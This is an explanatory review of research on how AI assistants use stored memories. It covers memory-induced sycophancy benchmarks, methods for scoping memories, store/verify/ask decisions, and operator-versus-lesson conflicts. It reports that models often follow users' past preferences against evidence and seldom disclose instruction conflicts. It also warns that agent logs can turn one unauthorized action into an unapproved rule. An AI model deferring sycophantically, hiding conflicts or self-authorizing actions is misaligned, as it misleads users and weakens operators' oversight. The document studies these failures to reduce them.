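Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, tested whether assistants give users' stored beliefs and preferences the right role in a decision. They call the main failure memory-induced sycophancy, which means following the user's past views where the task requires something else. Each test hides the relevant memories in a conversation of about ten turns, then asks a question that gives no hint about how to use them. There are five roles, shown here with the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash when it received the whole conversation or used one of two memory systems:

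| Correct role of the memory | Example | Whole conversation | A-Mem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the question is factual | The user associates Australia with Sydney and asks for the capital | 61.7% | 61.1% | 63.4% |
| Limited to its original scope | The user likes the cheapest travel, but this trip includes tired parents and knee pain | 79.0% | 83.0% | 28.0% |
| Below stronger evidence | The user prefers a familiar AI model, but the evidence favours another for accurate finance summaries | 59.7% | 82.6% | 41.7% |
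| Replaced by a newer preference | The user disliked music theory but now wants to study chord progressions | 77.7% | 73.4% | 56.9% |
| A proper basis for the answer | The user likes slow dramas and asks for a film to suit their taste | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.3% |

Without memory, the model answered 74.3% of the factual questions correctly. All seven memory systems in the study lowered this to between 56.3% and 63.4%. The smaller Qwen3-8B did much worse when the user's preference conflicted with the evidence. Given the whole conversation, it followed the preference almost every time and was right in 0.7% of cases.

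Some errors don't come from deferring to the user. Mem0 wrongly followed the memory in only 21.0% of the scope questions, so about half of its answers to them failed in some other way, perhaps because the details of the trip never reached the model. Retrieval failures don't explain all the errors either, because with Qwen3-8B, A-Mem always retrieved both the evidence and the conflicting preference, but the model chose correctly only 25.9% of the time.

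Xiang and colleagues also tried two short instructions on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A reminder to use memory only when appropriate raised accuracy on evidence conflicts by 31.6 points when the model had the whole conversation. But it lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points where the model should have used the preference. Chen, Bai and Yuille found the same trade-off with their warning to verify memories. The second instruction, asking "Are you sure?" after the answer, lowered average accuracy by 9.9 to 27.7 points in all four setups.

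An alternative is to decide what each memory may influence in the present task. Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *MemAdapter*, give the example of a stored fact that the user is a cardiologist. This is a good reason to use technical language when explaining a treatment guideline. It is no reason to recommend the treatment the user prefers when the patient's records favour another. On questions where every memory was accurate and relevant, adding the memories lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%, and every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. (The percentages fit a set of only 75 questions.)

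Their method has three stages:

1. For each memory, a model imagines different tasks in which the memory might come up, and works out what it could and couldn't support in each.
2. For the current task, the model writes an instruction stating which parts of the answer the memory may affect, how strongly, and which conclusions it can't justify.
3. The model answers and keeps an internal record of the source behind each major part, which it checks before the answer goes out.

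With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and A-Mem, average accuracy on the benchmark rose from 71.9% to 90.5%. Three ordinary rounds of reflection reached 85.8%, so the extra thinking accounted for much of the gain. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol gained less with A-Mem, from 85.8% to 89.0%, and its accuracy on questions that called for the preference fell from 79.7% to 70.7%. The model already resolved every evidence conflict correctly without the method. Ning and colleagues include several of the benchmark's creators, so an independent test would be useful.

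All these memories are about users rather than methods of work. The second stage would also work for a lesson about method, since it can separate what the lesson supports from what it doesn't. For example, the lesson "Always give a concrete answer" might affect how hard the assistant searches the passage about the bridge, but it can't justify naming a designer.

### Storing, checking or asking

Li, Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, tested a related choice. A model receives something from an earlier interaction and a later situation in which it might matter, then picks one of four actions:

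- Persist: store it as a lasting preference, rule or fact. "I always prefer dark mode" qualifies.
- Ephemeral: use it only in its original context. A request for APA citations in one report shouldn't affect an unrelated one.
- Verify: check an outside source. A restaurant that is open tonight may not be open next month.
- Clarify: ask the user. "Make it like last time" is unclear if several earlier documents fit.

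The last two actions resolve different doubts. The assistant can look up whether the restaurant is open, but only the user can say what "last time" meant. When storing and a weaker action seem equally good, the policy is to take the weaker one, on the assumption that a wrong lasting memory does more harm than an unnecessary question. Li and colleagues didn't measure the harm from either.

The main test had 70 items. People who hadn't written them chose the correct labels: 18 to store, 22 to use once, 18 to check and 12 to ask about. The models either named an action after reading the four definitions, or called one of four tools. These are the mistakes, with counts worked out from the published rates:

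| Model | Response | Correct, of 70 | Stored wrongly | Checked wrongly | Asked wrongly | Failed to ask, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Label | 44 | 2 | 19 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Tool | 36 | 10 | 6 | 17 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Label | 57 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Tool | 37 | 7 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Label | 39 | 17 | 13 | 0 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Tool | 24 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
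| Gemma4-E4B | Label | 44 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemma4-E4B | Tool | 11 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

With tools, the two Claude models asked far more questions but identified hardly any more of the cases that needed one. Gemma called the storage tool 41 times and never asked a question. The tool prompt was also worded differently, so the tools may not be the cause. Adding five rules to the label prompt raised Haiku's score from 44 to 60 and reduced the number of needed questions it missed from six to three. The smaller models still missed most of the needed questions, although the rules left out some of the situations that call for one.

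Twelve items are too few to estimate rates precisely. Someone could also get 80% right by knowing only which of seven categories each item belongs to and the most common answer in each category. The test measures only the choice, so it doesn't show whether better choices lead to better work later.

### Three conflicts

A reasonable way to combine the positions is for the assistant to use guidance to learn facts, leave choices to the people entitled to make them, and report conflicts over facts or choices. Three invented cases show how this works.

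In the first case, an operator instructs an agent to fetch orders from version 1 of a company's order service. The agent has written a lesson that version 1 has shut down and version 2 works. Under strict subordination, the job fails every night. But the instruction combines a factual assumption, that version 1 still works, with a choice of which version to use. The agent can test the assumption by calling version 1. If the service responds, the agent uses it and flags the lesson as doubtful. If the service returns a shutdown notice, the agent has evidence independent of its lesson, but it still has no approval to use version 2. The operator may have avoided version 2 for a reason, such as test orders mixed in with real ones. The operator could approve version 2 in advance as a fallback for reading orders. If the job changes orders, the agent should skip that step and report it.

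Operator instructions sometimes conflict. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, a 2026 analysis of these instruction files, confirmed 16 such cases. One file required new components to go in two different folders. A learned lesson about where the existing components are would help the agent choose between them, as long as the agent reports its choice.

In the second case, an operator requires bare JSON, but a learned lesson to explain the reasoning first would make more answers correct, as Han and Kim's results suggest it can. However strong the evidence for the lesson, it concerns accuracy, and the operator may care more that the next program can read every output. The guidance therefore shouldn't change the format. The assistant or its developer should instead report the measured difference in accuracy, since the operator may not know that the format rule lowers it. If the system has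 a separate reasoning channel, the operator may be able to get both the higher accuracy and bare JSON.

In the third case, a user has asked the assistant always to give a best guess, and a benchmark requires UNANSWERABLE when the passage doesn't settle the question. The preference is genuine and recent, and it has the user's authority, so a careless version of conditional authority would apply it here. But that authority covers the user's own questions, and the benchmark's designers decide what counts as an answer in their test. Pandey makes the same point about τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which departing from the written policy is an error by definition. If the assistant guesses, its score also can't be compared with others. The simplest solution is to run the benchmark without personal memories, unless it is meant to test them. When the user later asks a question of their own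 and no operator rule forbids guessing, the preference should apply again.

### Reporting a conflict when nobody can reply

Models seldom report conflicts unless prompted. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles of equal rank, such as buyer and seller. The models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of responses when asked directly whether the roles were compatible, but stated it in only 22% while doing a task. In Pandey's tests of three open-weight models, 89% of runs did not disclose a contradiction between memory and a skill. When the agent acted through a tool call, it wrote no accompanying text 98.8% of the time. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) ran a keyword search on replies to pairs of conflicting instructions. Of the replies that followed one of the two instructions, at most 2.92%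 flagged the conflict or hedged.

Asking the model directly about conflicts therefore seems to work better than hoping it will mention them unprompted. After the job, the developer could use a separate call to ask whether any note conflicted with a line in the task prompt. For agents that act through tools, the developer could add a required field for conflicts to the tool call, because the agent may not write any other text.

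Asking a person is expensive in an automated run. Let $p$ be the chance that the task prompt is wrong on the disputed point, $L$ the loss from following it anyway, and $w$ the cost of waiting for an answer. Even if the answer is always right, asking is worthwhile only if

$$p\,L > w$$

Suppose a format rule has a 10% chance of being out of date, and following an outdated rule would cause an hour of rework. Asking is then worth at most six minutes of delay, but a question sent at midnight may wait eight hours for an answer. In a benchmark, nobody will answer, and the task will probably fail. Unnecessary questions add more delay, and 17 of the 24 questions that Haiku asked through a tool in Li and colleagues' test were unnecessary.

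The calculation changes if following the task would delete records that nobody can restore. The agent should then skip the deletion, finish whatever doesn't depend on it, and leave the decision pending. For reversible steps it should follow the task and write a log entry. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists what makes the use of a memory accountable: its source, the circumstances of its retrieval, whether it is still valid, any conflict, and its later influence. For the bridge question, an entry could look like this:

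| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Note | "Always give a concrete answer" |
| Source | Lesson the system wrote after an earlier job; no human approval |
| Retrieval | Inserted because the earlier question had similar wording |
| Validity | Not tested on unanswerable questions |
| Conflict | Task line 3 requires UNANSWERABLE |
| Influence | None; the assistant followed line 3 |
| Needed from a person | Delete the note or limit it to answerable questions |

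The log is separate from the output, so the JSON stays intact. Software should fill in the source and retrieval fields for every note it inserts, even when no conflict is reported, because the model may miss one. Grouping identical conflicts into one entry with a count would keep a nightly job from logging the same conflict a thousand times.

The log shouldn't feed back into the guidance unchecked. Cerruti and colleagues warn that an agent's own records can make an unauthorized action appear permitted. For example, the entry "used version 2 after version 1 failed" records what happened once, but a component that writes lessons might turn it into "use version 2", a rule that nobody approved.
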